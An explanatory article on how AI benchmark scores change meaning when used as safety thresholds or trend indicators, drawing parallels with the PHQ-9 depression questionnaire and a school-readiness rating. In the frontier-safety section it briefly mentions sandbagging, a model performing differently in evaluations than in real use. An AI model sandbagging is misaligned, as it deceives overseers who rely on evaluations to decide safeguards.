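# How AI capability benchmarks change meaning when used as safety thresholds or trend indicators

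## What a benchmark score means and how its meaning depends on use

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A mathematics benchmark might consist of 500 problems with known answers, and a model's score would be the percentage it gets right. Researchers built most benchmarks to find out whether one model or training method beats another. AI companies now also use the scores to help decide whether a new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and analysts compare scores from different years to show how fast the field is moving.

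A score can be good evidence for one of these purposes and poor evidence for another. Psychologists and educational researchers faced the same problem with questionnaires and school tests, and developed much of the vocabulary for it decades before anyone tested a language model.

### Validity

A construct is a quality that a test is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly, such as depression, school readiness or coding ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which can be measured directly, such as a model's accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook. The paper imagines a model that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. An observer might conclude that the model can also answer the textbook questions, or that it reasons about mathematics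 as well as a human expert. The first conclusion is a fairly small step from the results, because Olympiad problems often require the same techniques. The second also involves common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad results are weak evidence of either. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The idea that validity belongs to the use, not just to the test, comes mainly from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. In a 1989 handbook chapter, Messick treated validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory justify the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. On this view, a claim that a test is valid is incomplete unless it specifies what the test is used for.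 An optician's letter chart, for example, is good evidence of who needs glasses but rather weak evidence of who drives safely. Anyone who wants to use the chart for driving licences needs evidence about driving.

Anita Hubley and Bruno Zumbo developed Messick's account in *Social Indicators Research* in 2011. They stress two faults that every measure has to some degree. A measure may leave out part of the construct, as a coding benchmark does if it contains only short, self-contained puzzles. Something other than the construct may also affect the score. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is a fault of the second kind, because a model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out.

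Messick's claim that the consequences of testing bear on validity drew more objection than any other part of his account. Critics replied that consequences depend on what people choose to do with a test, which is a matter of policy. Messick (1998), in *Test Validity*, answered that he was concerned with the side effects of legitimate use, not with misuse. Hubley and Zumbo agree, and also count consequences as another kind of evidence about what a score means. Their example is a state mathematics test that leads teachers to teach to the test. The score then partly reflects practice on that kind of question, so the same mark no longer represents the same grasp of mathematics. (Social scientists know the general pattern as Campbell's law: the more weight decisions put on an indicator, the more people distort it.) Validation therefore has to continue, with new evidence for each new use and further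 checks on existing uses once people have started to respond to them.

Salaudeen and colleagues point to a 2004 dissent by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who held that validity is a property of the test itself. On their view, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "validity" should cover. Someone who sides with Borsboom still needs evidence before treating a valid test of coding as a warning of cyberattacks, but wouldn't call it evidence of the test's validity.

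### One score, three questions

If a hypothetical model answers 350 of 500 benchmark questions correctly, it scores 70%. If the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 4 points, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool is probably between 66% and 74%.

A software team choosing a tool wants to know how good this one model is at tasks of this kind, so the error in its single score matters. The 4-point margin covers only the part of that error that comes from luck in the choice of questions. It doesn't cover a clumsy prompt, a scoring script that rejects right answers, or contamination, each of which shifts the score consistently in one direction. Ten times as many questions would cut the margin to 1.3 points but wouldn't correct those faults. Still, the team can tolerate a good deal of error, because it would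 probably make the same choice at 67% as at 72%.

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model scoring 72% or more. That number is a cut-off, a score that separates one class from another. The invented model scores just below it, so the requirement doesn't apply. But given only this score, there is about a one-in-six chance that the model's true rate is 72% or higher. A model with a true rate of 73%, which should have the stronger safeguards, would score below the cut-off about three times in ten. If the cut-off were 50%, the same margin of error would hardly matter.

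The risk with a cut-off is therefore that it misclassifies models near the line, and how much this matters depends on which mistake is worse. A company that worries most about missing a dangerous model could lower the line to 68%, which would catch the 73% model nearly every time but also cause many false alarms. This arithmetic doesn't show that danger begins at or near 72%, which is a claim about harm and needs evidence from outside the benchmark.

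An analyst who wants to know how much the field has improved might use the benchmark as a trend indicator, comparing today's 70% with the 62% that the best model scored on the same questions a year ago. The rise is 8 points, with a margin of about 6 if the two results are treated as independent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the two scores may not be comparable. Suppose the newer model is no more skilled than the old one but has memorised the answers to 105 of the 500 questions. If it gets those right, plus 62% of the other 395, it scores 70%, so a leak of about a fifth of the benchmark would account for the entire rise. More attempts per question or better tools can also raise a score for reasons that have little to do with the model. A measure has drifted when the meaning of its scores changes while its name and scoring method stay the same.

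A trend line also flattens when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Once scores reach 98%, they can rise by at most two points, however much the models improve.

An error that makes a benchmark score unreliable for one use can be nearly harmless for another. Suppose the scoring script wrongly rejects one in twenty correct answers from every model. All scores shrink by the same proportion, so the trend keeps its shape, but the 72% cut-off now lets through models whose true rate is almost 76%.

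Hubley and Zumbo add that if people read a measure as a description of a neighbourhood or a country, evidence that it works for individuals is not enough, and it needs evidence from that level too. In AI the "individual" is one model, and the "group" is either the class of models that fall under one rule or the field as a whole. The analogy needs care because a school district has thousands of pupils, whereas there are few leading models, and several may come from one company and share much of their training data. Most charts of progress also follow the best score so far rather than an average, and the best score tends to overstate the model's true rate. If ten models all had a true rate of 70% and each took the 500-question test once, with independent luck, the best of them would typically score about 73%.

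### Capability thresholds and their neighbours

Cut-offs matter most in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will test their most advanced models for the ability to cause severe harm and what protections they will add in response. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, and nine of them included capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards.

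OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two of these levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them during development. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, some lower Tracked Capability Levels. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels which, like moving the invented cut-off from 72% to 68%, are meant to give warning before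 a model can cross a critical level between two assessments.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each level to required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that lists each threshold alongside the company's own plans and its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

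Most of these thresholds are described in words, without a score. One of Anthropic's concerns AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Someone has to decide what test result would meet that description. OpenAI writes only that its evaluations indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations it will use to decide. METR names xAI and Magic as companies that rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. Whether a threshold has been met can also depend on what is being assessed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its overall rate of progress met its threshold for AI-driven research, but that its newest model did not.

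Many of the tests behind such judgements are rule-out evaluations, which means that failing one shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but passing does not show that the model has it. A model that cannot answer written questions about viruses will probably not be much help in a laboratory, but a model that answers them all may or may not be. Google relies on this logic when it treats a model below all of its levels as an acceptable risk, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities that severe harm would require. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google could not rule out that the recent model of that name had crossed various thresholds, which is a weaker statement than saying that it had.

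A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own assessors do. OpenAI lists "sandbagging" as another concern, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions.

Companies and governments can also set thresholds on something other than a model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can forecast that number early, which helps explain its appeal to lawmakers, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. A risk threshold directly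 limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Risk is closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues also worry that companies would have a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

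They advise deciding first how much risk is acceptable, then working back to the abilities at which a model would exceed it, and basing most decisions on those abilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise treats capability thresholds as a workable compromise. It warns that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and catch large harmless ones, and that a capability threshold can fail to account for how people will use a model after its release. A benchmark score used in this way is evidence of an ability, which is in turn evidence of a risk, and either link can be weak.

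Researchers have long tracked training progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI now suggests using it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for capability thresholds that all developers would share, and calls it the closest thing it has to an IQ for models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Poor comparability hardly matters when a company follows its own models from month to month, but it would be a serious problem for a threshold that every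 company had to observe.

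## A depression questionnaire used to estimate how many people are depressed

A cut-off puts some cases in the wrong class. A count of the cases above it therefore includes some that don't belong and misses some that do, and these errors may not cancel out. The PHQ-9, a short depression questionnaire, is a well-studied example. Doctors use it to find patients who may need treatment, and researchers and governments use it to estimate how many people are depressed.

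### A score of 10 as a reason to look further

People filling in the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as feeling down, sleeping badly and having little energy. These problems correspond to the nine symptoms American psychiatrists use to diagnose major depression. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27.

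Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested the questionnaire on 6,000 patients. A mental health professional who had not seen the answers interviewed 580 of them by telephone and diagnosed 41 with major depression. Of those 41, 36 had scored 10 or more, so a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity (the share of true cases a test identifies) of 88%. Of the other 539 patients, 472 had scored below 10, so the specificity (the share of non-cases a test correctly rules out) was also 88%. Kroenke and colleagues used 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the boundaries between grades of severity, partly because doctors would find them easy to remember. A score of 10 has since become the standard cut-off for screening.

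In screening, a score of 10 or more is a reason for a fuller interview. The score doesn't show whether someone sleeps badly because of depression, a physical illness or a recent bereavement, and Kroenke and colleagues expected a doctor to rule out such explanations before making a diagnosis. Missing a depressed patient is usually worse than holding an unnecessary interview, so a low cut-off makes sense even though it produces many false alarms. Among the 580 patients, 103 scored 10 or more, and 67 of those did not have major depression. That is acceptable in a clinic, but reporting the share above the cut-off as the rate of major depression would have given 18%, when the rate based on interviews was 7%.

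Researchers often use questionnaires to estimate how many people are depressed, because interviews take time and trained staff. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses* (Levis, Yan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 69 studies that pooled earlier research on the prevalence of depression, meaning the share of a population that has it at a given time. Only 10% of the prevalence figures in those studies' abstracts came from diagnostic interviews alone. The rest relied wholly or partly on questionnaires and rating scales.

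### How the false alarms add up

More recent research puts both the sensitivity and the specificity of the usual cut-off, a score of 10 or more, at about 85%. If 100 people in a town of 1,000 have major depression, the questionnaire flags 85 of them. It also flags 15% of the 900 who don't have it, or 135 people. In all, it flags 220 people, so a true rate of 10% appears as 22%.

If the true rate were 5%, the questionnaire would flag 42.5 of the 50 depressed people, on average, and 142.5 of the other 950. That makes 185, or 18.5%. The general formula is:

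share above the cut-off = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With both accuracy figures at 0.85, this comes to 0.15 + 0.70 × the true rate.

| True rate of major depression | Share scoring 10 or more | Share of those high scorers who have major depression |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 23% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 20% | 29% | 59% |
| 40% | 43% | 79% |

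The overstatement is largest where depression is rare, because there are more healthy people to flag wrongly and fewer depressed people to miss. This also makes the share above the cut-off a poor trend indicator. If a health programme halved the true rate from 10% to 5%, the share above the cut-off would fall only from 22% to 18.5%, a drop of about a sixth. If the programme eliminated depression, 15% of people would still score above the cut-off.

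Someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the formula backwards. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978:

true rate = (share above the cut-off + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first figure this gives (0.22 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. For the second it gives 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%. The correction recovers both true rates exactly only because the example assumes the accuracy figures are exact.

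### The questionnaire against the interview

Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, measured the overstatement in real patients. They obtained the individual records of 9,242 people from 44 studies. Each person had filled in the PHQ-9 and, within two weeks, had a diagnostic interview designed for experienced clinicians, who can rephrase questions and use their own judgement. Pooled across the studies, 24.6% of people scored 10 or more, while 12.1% had major depression according to the interviews. The formula above would turn a true rate of 12.1% into 23.5%, so it is about right on average.

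Individual studies varied widely. The questionnaire's figure ranged from 0.7 to 10 times the interview's, with a median of 1.9, so it was too low in at least one study. The overstatement tended to be larger where depression was rarer. In the 17 studies where interviewers diagnosed fewer than 10% of people, the questionnaire rate was on average 3.8 times the interview rate, compared with 1.3 times in the 11 studies where they diagnosed 20% or more. Chance could explain some of this difference, because a study whose interviews happened to find few cases would fall in the first group and also have a high ratio. Nearly all the participants were patients in healthcare settings, so the doubling may not apply to the general public.

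Raising the cut-off can correct the estimate on average, but not reliably in individual studies. Levis and colleagues tried every possible cut-off and found that 14 worked best, giving a pooled prevalence within half a percentage point of the interview estimate. But in more than half of the studies, the share scoring 14 or more still differed from the interview rate by at least a quarter of that rate. For a new study, they calculated that the error would probably lie between 14 percentage points too low and 15 too high, a range too wide to be useful in a population where perhaps one person in ten is depressed. They found no characteristic of the studies or patients, such as age, sex or type of clinic, that predicted the direction of the error.

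A fixed cut-off gives the right total only when the number of depressed people it misses equals the number of healthy people it flags. Among the 580 patients in the original study, a cut-off of 14 correctly identified 73% of cases and 94% of non-cases. With those figures, the two kinds of error balance when the true rate of depression is about 18%. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate is 9.4%, and if it is 40%, the estimate is 33%. Sensitivity and specificity also vary from place to place, which changes the rate at which the errors balance.

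A questionnaire and an interview can give similar totals while often classing different people as depressed. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, a survey of 4,483 German adults, used a stricter scoring rule that counts frequent symptoms instead of adding up points. The questionnaire classed 2.7% of people as depressed, and a standard interview classed 3.9%. But only about half of the people the questionnaire classed as depressed were also classed that way by the interview, and the questionnaire identified fewer than four in ten of the people the interview did.

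### Why the correction fails in a single survey

The Rogan-Gladen formula needs the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity in the population being studied, which researchers rarely have. Borrowing the figures from elsewhere can give an impossible result. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025), a National Center for Health Statistics report, estimates that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over had depression, defined as a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, in a given two-week period between August 2021 and August 2023. With the usual 85% for both sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.131 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about −2.7%.

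Even if nobody in the country were depressed, a specificity of 85% would mean that 15% scored 10 or more. The specificity must therefore be higher among the general public than in the studies that produced the 85%. False positives are probably more common in clinics, where people are more likely to be tired, sleep badly or eat little because of another illness.

*Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) applies a more careful correction to answers that 8,301 adults gave to the same survey before the pandemic. Its statistical model treats sensitivity and specificity as uncertain and works out which true rates are compatible with the answers. With no prior assumption about how common depression is, the plausible ranges for the true rate were very wide, from 0.2% to 12.7% at a cut-off of 13 and from 0.3% to 87.8% at a cut-off of 5. At a cut-off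 of 12, the range was 1.3% to 8.2%, but this analysis assumed from the start that the rate was very probably below 10%, so part of the precision came from that assumption.

The ranges are wide because a small error in specificity changes the estimate a lot when a condition is rare. About 9.5% of these adults scored 10 or more. If sensitivity is 85%, the corrected rate is 5.6% at a specificity of 95% but under 1% at a specificity of 91%, and surveying more people wouldn't show which specificity is right.

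Sensitivity is uncertain too. In *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder*, a study of Dutch general-practice patients, the 176 people with major depression had a median score of 9. At least half of them therefore scored below the usual cutoff, compared with the roughly 15% expected from the pooled research. The interview used to diagnose depression may explain some of this gap. The Dutch study used a fully scripted interview, and Levis and colleagues found that such interviews classify more people with mild symptoms as depressed.

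### When cheap monitoring works

The main defence of the questionnaire is that it is practical for large surveys. *Prevalence and variability of current depressive disorder in 27 European countries* (Arias de la Torre, Vilagut and colleagues, 2021) used an eight-item version with 258,888 people and reported that 6.4% had a current depressive disorder, ranging from 2.6% in the Czech Republic to 10.3% in Iceland. In a reply about the study's limitations, Arias de la Torre (2021) pointed out that clinical interviews on that scale would not have been feasible.

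That is a good reason to use a questionnaire, but the share of people scoring above 10 is still not a diagnosis rate. *Prevalence estimates of major depressive disorder in 27 European countries* (Fischer, Zocholl et al., 2023) reanalysed the same survey, allowing for the questionnaire's errors, and could not establish that the rate of major depression differed between any of the countries. Real differences may still exist, but the questionnaire is too inaccurate to reveal them by itself.

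Arias de la Torre and colleagues later argued that such surveys are mainly meant to find and compare vulnerable groups, and that their own definition of depressive disorder was broader than major depression. Their critics, Fischer and colleagues, agree in *Correspondence on population health surveys and screening tools for depressive disorders* (2023) that the answers are meaningful data on the burden of symptoms. But they reject calling the share of people above a cut-off a prevalence, because nobody has shown that a score of 10 separates people who meet the broader definition from people who don't.

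There is good evidence that PHQ-9 scores track distress. In a study by Kroenke and colleagues, primary-care patients with the lowest scores reported that symptoms had disrupted their usual activities on 2.4 days in the past three months, compared with 11.4 days for patients scoring 10 to 14 and 28.1 days for those scoring 20 or more. Of the 67 interviewed patients whom the questionnaire wrongly flagged for major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder. So people who are wrongly flagged are often struggling, and a survey that reports average scores can provide accurate and useful information about distress without interviews. A clinic can also use the share of patients scoring above 10 to predict how many follow-up interviews its staff will have to do.

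The questionnaire can also track changes over time if its error rates stay the same. The reported rate then moves in the same direction as the true rate, but by fewer percentage points. However, the error rates can change without anyone noticing. Brody and Hughes report that depression in the United States rose from 8.2% in 2013–2014 to 13.1% in 2021–2023. If sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% throughout, the corrected rate rose from 4.0% to 10.1%, a much steeper relative rise than the published one. But if specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the published figures would be almost exactly the same even if the true rate had stayed at 4%.

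When the survey resumed in August 2021 after the pandemic interruption, participants began hearing the depression questions through a computer and entering the answers themselves. People may admit more to a computer than to an interviewer, so a score of 10 may not indicate quite the same level of depression as it did before. Brody and Hughes mention the change but do not adjust for it.

Other evidence suggests that at least some of the rise is real. Gallup (2026), which asks Americans about diagnoses of depression instead of using the PHQ-9, found that the rate of current depression among adults under 30 rose from 13.0% in late 2017 to 28.0% in 2026. But diagnoses also go up when more people seek help or more doctors screen for depression, so we can't tell from this how much of the increase in the government's survey came from the new way of asking. Köse and colleagues recommend giving clinical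 interviews to a subsample of the people surveyed. If the government's survey had done that in both periods, researchers could check directly whether a score of 10 meant the same thing in each.

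## A school-readiness rating that describes neighbourhoods instead of children

The PHQ-9 began as a questionnaire for individual patients and was later used to describe populations. From the start, researchers designed the Early Development Instrument (EDI), a questionnaire about children aged around five, to describe populations. Kindergarten teachers fill in a form for each child, but the results describe neighbourhoods, school districts and provinces. With the EDI, the usual mistake is therefore to treat a neighbourhood's result as a fact about a child who lives there.

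### What teachers rate

Magdalena Janus and Dan Offord created the EDI at McMaster University in Ontario in the late 1990s, after the Canadian government had promised to report on children's readiness to learn. Its roughly 100 questions cover five areas: physical health, social competence, emotional maturity, language and cognitive skills, and communication together with general knowledge. A teacher might record whether a child can count to 20, gets into fights or arrives at school hungry. Each area's score is the average of its answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and there is no total score. Teachers complete the forms in the second half of the school year, when they know their pupils, and spend 7 to 20 minutes on each.

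In most clinical tests of readiness, a trained examiner sets tasks for one child, often to decide whether that child needs help or should start school later. Janus and Offord (2007), in *Development and Psychometric Properties of the Early Development Instrument (EDI)*, cite research finding that one such test, the Gesell School Readiness Test, was wrong about 60% of the time when it classed a child as not ready, judging by first-grade results.

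Janus and Offord did not validate the EDI for decisions about individual children, which need a more reliable test than group comparisons do. When a schoolteacher and a child-care teacher rated the same 53 children, the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations between teachers' and parents' scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.64. Random errors like these largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of children, but not in one child's score.

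### The lowest tenth of a baseline population

The EDI counts a child as vulnerable if they score in the lowest tenth in at least one of the five areas. Curtin, Browne and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Early Development Instrument* that clinical cut-offs usually include fewer children, so a tenth should include some whose difficulties are harder to diagnose. But the tenth is a convention, and nobody has shown that serious trouble begins there.

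The share of vulnerable children also depends on how far the five areas overlap. If the same children made up the lowest 10% in every area, 10% would be vulnerable. If the areas were unrelated, the figure would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Australia's first national count gave 23.6%. The number is mainly useful for comparing places and years, and it doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of Australian children had a developmental disorder.

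Those comparisons work only if the cut-off stays fixed. Suppose 10% of children score below 6 in the baseline year, and 15% do ten years later. If analysts recalculated the cut-off to capture the lowest tenth of the new scores, it might fall to 5.5 and the share below it would be 10% again. The trend would be flat however much the children's scores had changed. Separate cut-offs for each town would hide differences between towns in the same way. *The Early Development Instrument* (Janus, Brinkman and colleagues, 2007), the questionnaire's handbook, therefore recommends a provincial baseline for trends or, where a province has none, cut-offs from a reference sample of 116,860 children.

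The handbook also gives evidence that the category predicts later difficulties. Researchers in British Columbia matched EDI results to the Grade 4 tests the same children were due to take. Among children who had not been vulnerable in any area, 12% did not pass numeracy, counting those who missed the test. The rate was 22% for children vulnerable in one area and 56% for those vulnerable in four or five. A district with many vulnerable children can therefore expect more children to struggle later. But 78% of children vulnerable in one area passed, as did 44% of those vulnerable in four or five, so the category is a poor forecast for an individual child.

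### Six Australian censuses

Australia has used an adapted EDI since 2009 for the Australian Early Development Census (AEDC), which is held every three years and covers nearly all children in their first year of school. According to the AEDC's *How to interpret data*, the cut-offs come from the 2009 results and will stay the same for all future censuses. The Mitchell Institute's *The Australian Early Development Census 2024* (2025) notes that the 2009 shares were not exactly 10%, because the census used natural breaks in the scores close to that point. A child is "on track" in an area if they score above the lowest quarter of the 2009 children.

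| Share of children | 2009 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable in at least one area | 23.6% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| On track in all five areas | 50.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| Vulnerable in social competence | 9.5% | 9.6% | 10.7% |

The Victorian Government's *Victorian trends from the Australian Early Development Census* (2025) gives the national rates for social competence in the years between: 9.3% in 2012, 9.9% in 2015 and 9.8% in 2018. These rates barely moved, so the 2024 figure stands out. The AEDC (2025) also reported that 12.5% of children were vulnerable in two or more areas in 2024, up from 11.4% in 2021 and the highest rate in any of the six censuses.

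Whether Australian children are doing better than in 2009 depends on the indicator. Nationally, a larger share are on track in all five developmental domains, about the same share are vulnerable in at least one, and a record share are vulnerable in two or more. These results are compatible because the group that is neither vulnerable nor fully on track has shrunk from about 26% to 24%. According to the Mitchell Institute, the share of children fully on track has fallen since 2009 in the most disadvantaged fifth of areas and risen in the other four fifths.

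Chance can't plausibly explain the national rise since 2021, because the 2024 census covered 288,483 children. But it matters a great deal in small communities. Two more vulnerable children would raise the rate from 10% to 11% in a community of 200 children, but from 10% to 20% in a community of 20. The AEDC therefore publishes a "critical difference", the smallest change that readers should treat as more than chance in a community of a given size.

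A fixed cut-off doesn't keep teachers' standards the same. The Mitchell Institute points out that different teachers complete each census, and that changes in their training or greater awareness of children's behaviour may have affected the 2024 results. The largest rise was in emotional maturity, where the vulnerable share went from 8.5% to 10.0%. This is one of the two areas where Janus and Offord found that parents and teachers agreed least. If teachers across the country became quicker to notice restlessness, more children would fall below the 2009 line even if their behaviour hadn't changed. Averaging many teachers' ratings would not remove a shift they all shared. Still, researchers in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom have reported similar small declines since the pandemic, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

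### When a pattern holds for areas but not for children

A multilevel construct is a quality that may be meaningful both for individuals and for groups. A low score for emotional maturity describes how a child behaves, but a low neighbourhood average may have more to do with a shortage of preschool places. Zumbo, Maggino and Forer point out in *Validating Subjective Measures* that surveys like the EDI collect data on individuals to make decisions about groups, whereas the standard methods for validating a test were developed to study differences between individuals. Hubley and Zumbo used the EDI as one of their examples when they argued that a claim about neighbourhoods needs evidence from neighbourhoods.

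The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation found between groups also holds between the individuals in them. Here are two invented neighbourhoods with 100 children each:

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language children who are vulnerable | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Other children who are vulnerable | 28 of 80 (35%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All children who are vulnerable | 38 of 100 (38%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |

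Southside has three times as many children who speak English as a second language and half as much vulnerability. Yet within each neighbourhood, second-language children are 15 percentage points more likely to be vulnerable than other children. Something else about Southside, perhaps better preschools, helps all its children. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that second-language children are less likely to be vulnerable.

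In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson reported that American states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, even though immigrants were more likely than other residents to be illiterate. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where most people could read.

EDI research shows a similar contrast. Janus and Offord found that five-year-olds with English as a second language averaged 5.2 out of 10 for communication and general knowledge, compared with 7.8 for other children. Yet McRae, Muhajarine and colleagues, in *Immigrant and ethnic neighbourhood concentration and reduced child developmental vulnerability*, link a high concentration of immigrants in Canadian neighbourhoods with less vulnerability. Immigrants and second-language speakers are not the same group, but the findings don't contradict each other in any case, because the first compares children and the second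 compares neighbourhoods.

People can make the same mistake with AI benchmarks. Average coding and biology scores may rise together from year to year because models improve at both, but that doesn't show that the model with the highest coding score this year also has the highest biology score.

### What Forer tested, and how much depends on the teacher

*Validation of multilevel constructs* (Forer, 2009) tested whether the questions in each area of the EDI measure a single quality for individual children, and whether they do for classes and neighbourhoods. They did for children in all five areas, but the questions on physical health and those on emotional maturity did not for classes and neighbourhoods. Two neighbourhoods might then have the same low average for emotional maturity because children in one are often aggressive and children in the other are often anxious, and a programme that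 helped one neighbourhood might do little for the other.

Forer also found that teacher or classroom influences accounted for 19% to 25% of the variation in scores. Janus and Offord had earlier estimated that 20% to 31% of the variation lay between classes. Some of this must reflect real differences between classes, since classmates often come from the same streets. But teachers with graduate training gave higher scores for emotional maturity, and younger teachers gave higher scores for communication, which suggests that teachers' standards differ too. Stapleton, Yang and Hancock (2016), in *Construct Meaning in Multilevel Settings*, warn that scores within a group can be similar for reasons unrelated to the quality being measured.

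This makes a neighbourhood average less certain than it would be if the children's ratings were independent. For 100 children in five classes of 20, with a fifth of the variance between classes, the standard error of the average is √(0.2/5 + 0.8/100), or about 0.22 standard deviations. With independent ratings it would be √(1/100), or 0.10. Larger classes would hardly reduce the error, because it depends mostly on the number of teachers. According to the AEDC's 2024 national report, 16,723 teachers in 7,368 schools took part that year, or just over two per school, so the result for a suburb with one school may depend on the standards of two people.

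Differences between rich and poor areas account for much less of the variation between children. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Childhood development* (2025) reports that 61% of children in the least disadvantaged fifth of areas were on track in all five domains of development in 2024, compared with 41% in the most disadvantaged fifth. That is a large gap for a government deciding where to open preschools. But if the rates for the other three fifths lie between those two, the variance between the five groups is at most 0.10², or 0.01. The total variance in whether a child is on track is about 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.25, so no more than about 4% of it is between the groups. The rest is within them, partly between neighbourhoods and partly between children in the same neighbourhood.

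Later research found faults that matter for some uses of the rating but not others. Curtin and colleagues analysed ratings of 1,344 children in and around Cork, Ireland, using a Rasch model, which places children and questions on one scale and checks whether children with more of a quality tend to be rated higher on each question. Every area of development had some questions that didn't fit the model, and the physical health questions did not reliably separate children at different levels. In communication and general knowledge, 34% of children with complete answers got the highest possible score. This ceiling hides progress among the most able children but barely affects a count of those in the lowest tenth.

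Curtin and colleagues also found that 9 of the 30 questions on emotional maturity favoured girls over boys with the same overall level of maturity. That could distort a comparison between boys and girls, but it would matter much less when comparing two districts with similar numbers of each.

### Pressure to use the ratings differently

Because a form is completed for every child, a school could use it to pick out those who need help. Janus, Brinkman and Duku (2011) compared the language and cognitive section with a direct vocabulary test and found high specificity but low sensitivity, so a school that used it for screening would miss many children with a weak vocabulary. The EDI's owners try to prevent such uses with a licence that requires users to report results for groups, and the handbook advises extreme caution with groups of ten or fewer.

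Even correct results for areas can encourage people to draw conclusions about individuals. One example is the headline of *Your child's school readiness depends on where you live*, published in the trade publication The Sector. Where a child lives affects the odds, but 41% of children in the most disadvantaged areas were fully on track in 2024, and 39% of those in the least disadvantaged areas were not.

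Janus and Offord wanted to avoid labelling individual children as deficient. Published maps can move that label to a neighbourhood, and families in poor areas may reasonably object to it. A community's average can also hide large differences between its neighbourhoods. In one of the handbook's examples, 22% of children are vulnerable in one community and 28% in another, but the rates for individual neighbourhoods run from 5.7% to 26.5% in the first and from 10.5% to 46.7% in the second. The AEDC now reports the share of children on track alongside its two measures of vulnerability, which softens the label but doesn't remove it. Withholding local results would also have a drawback, because communities act on them. In a follow-up of communities in Ontario and Manitoba, 72% had started programmes to address weaknesses that the EDI had revealed.

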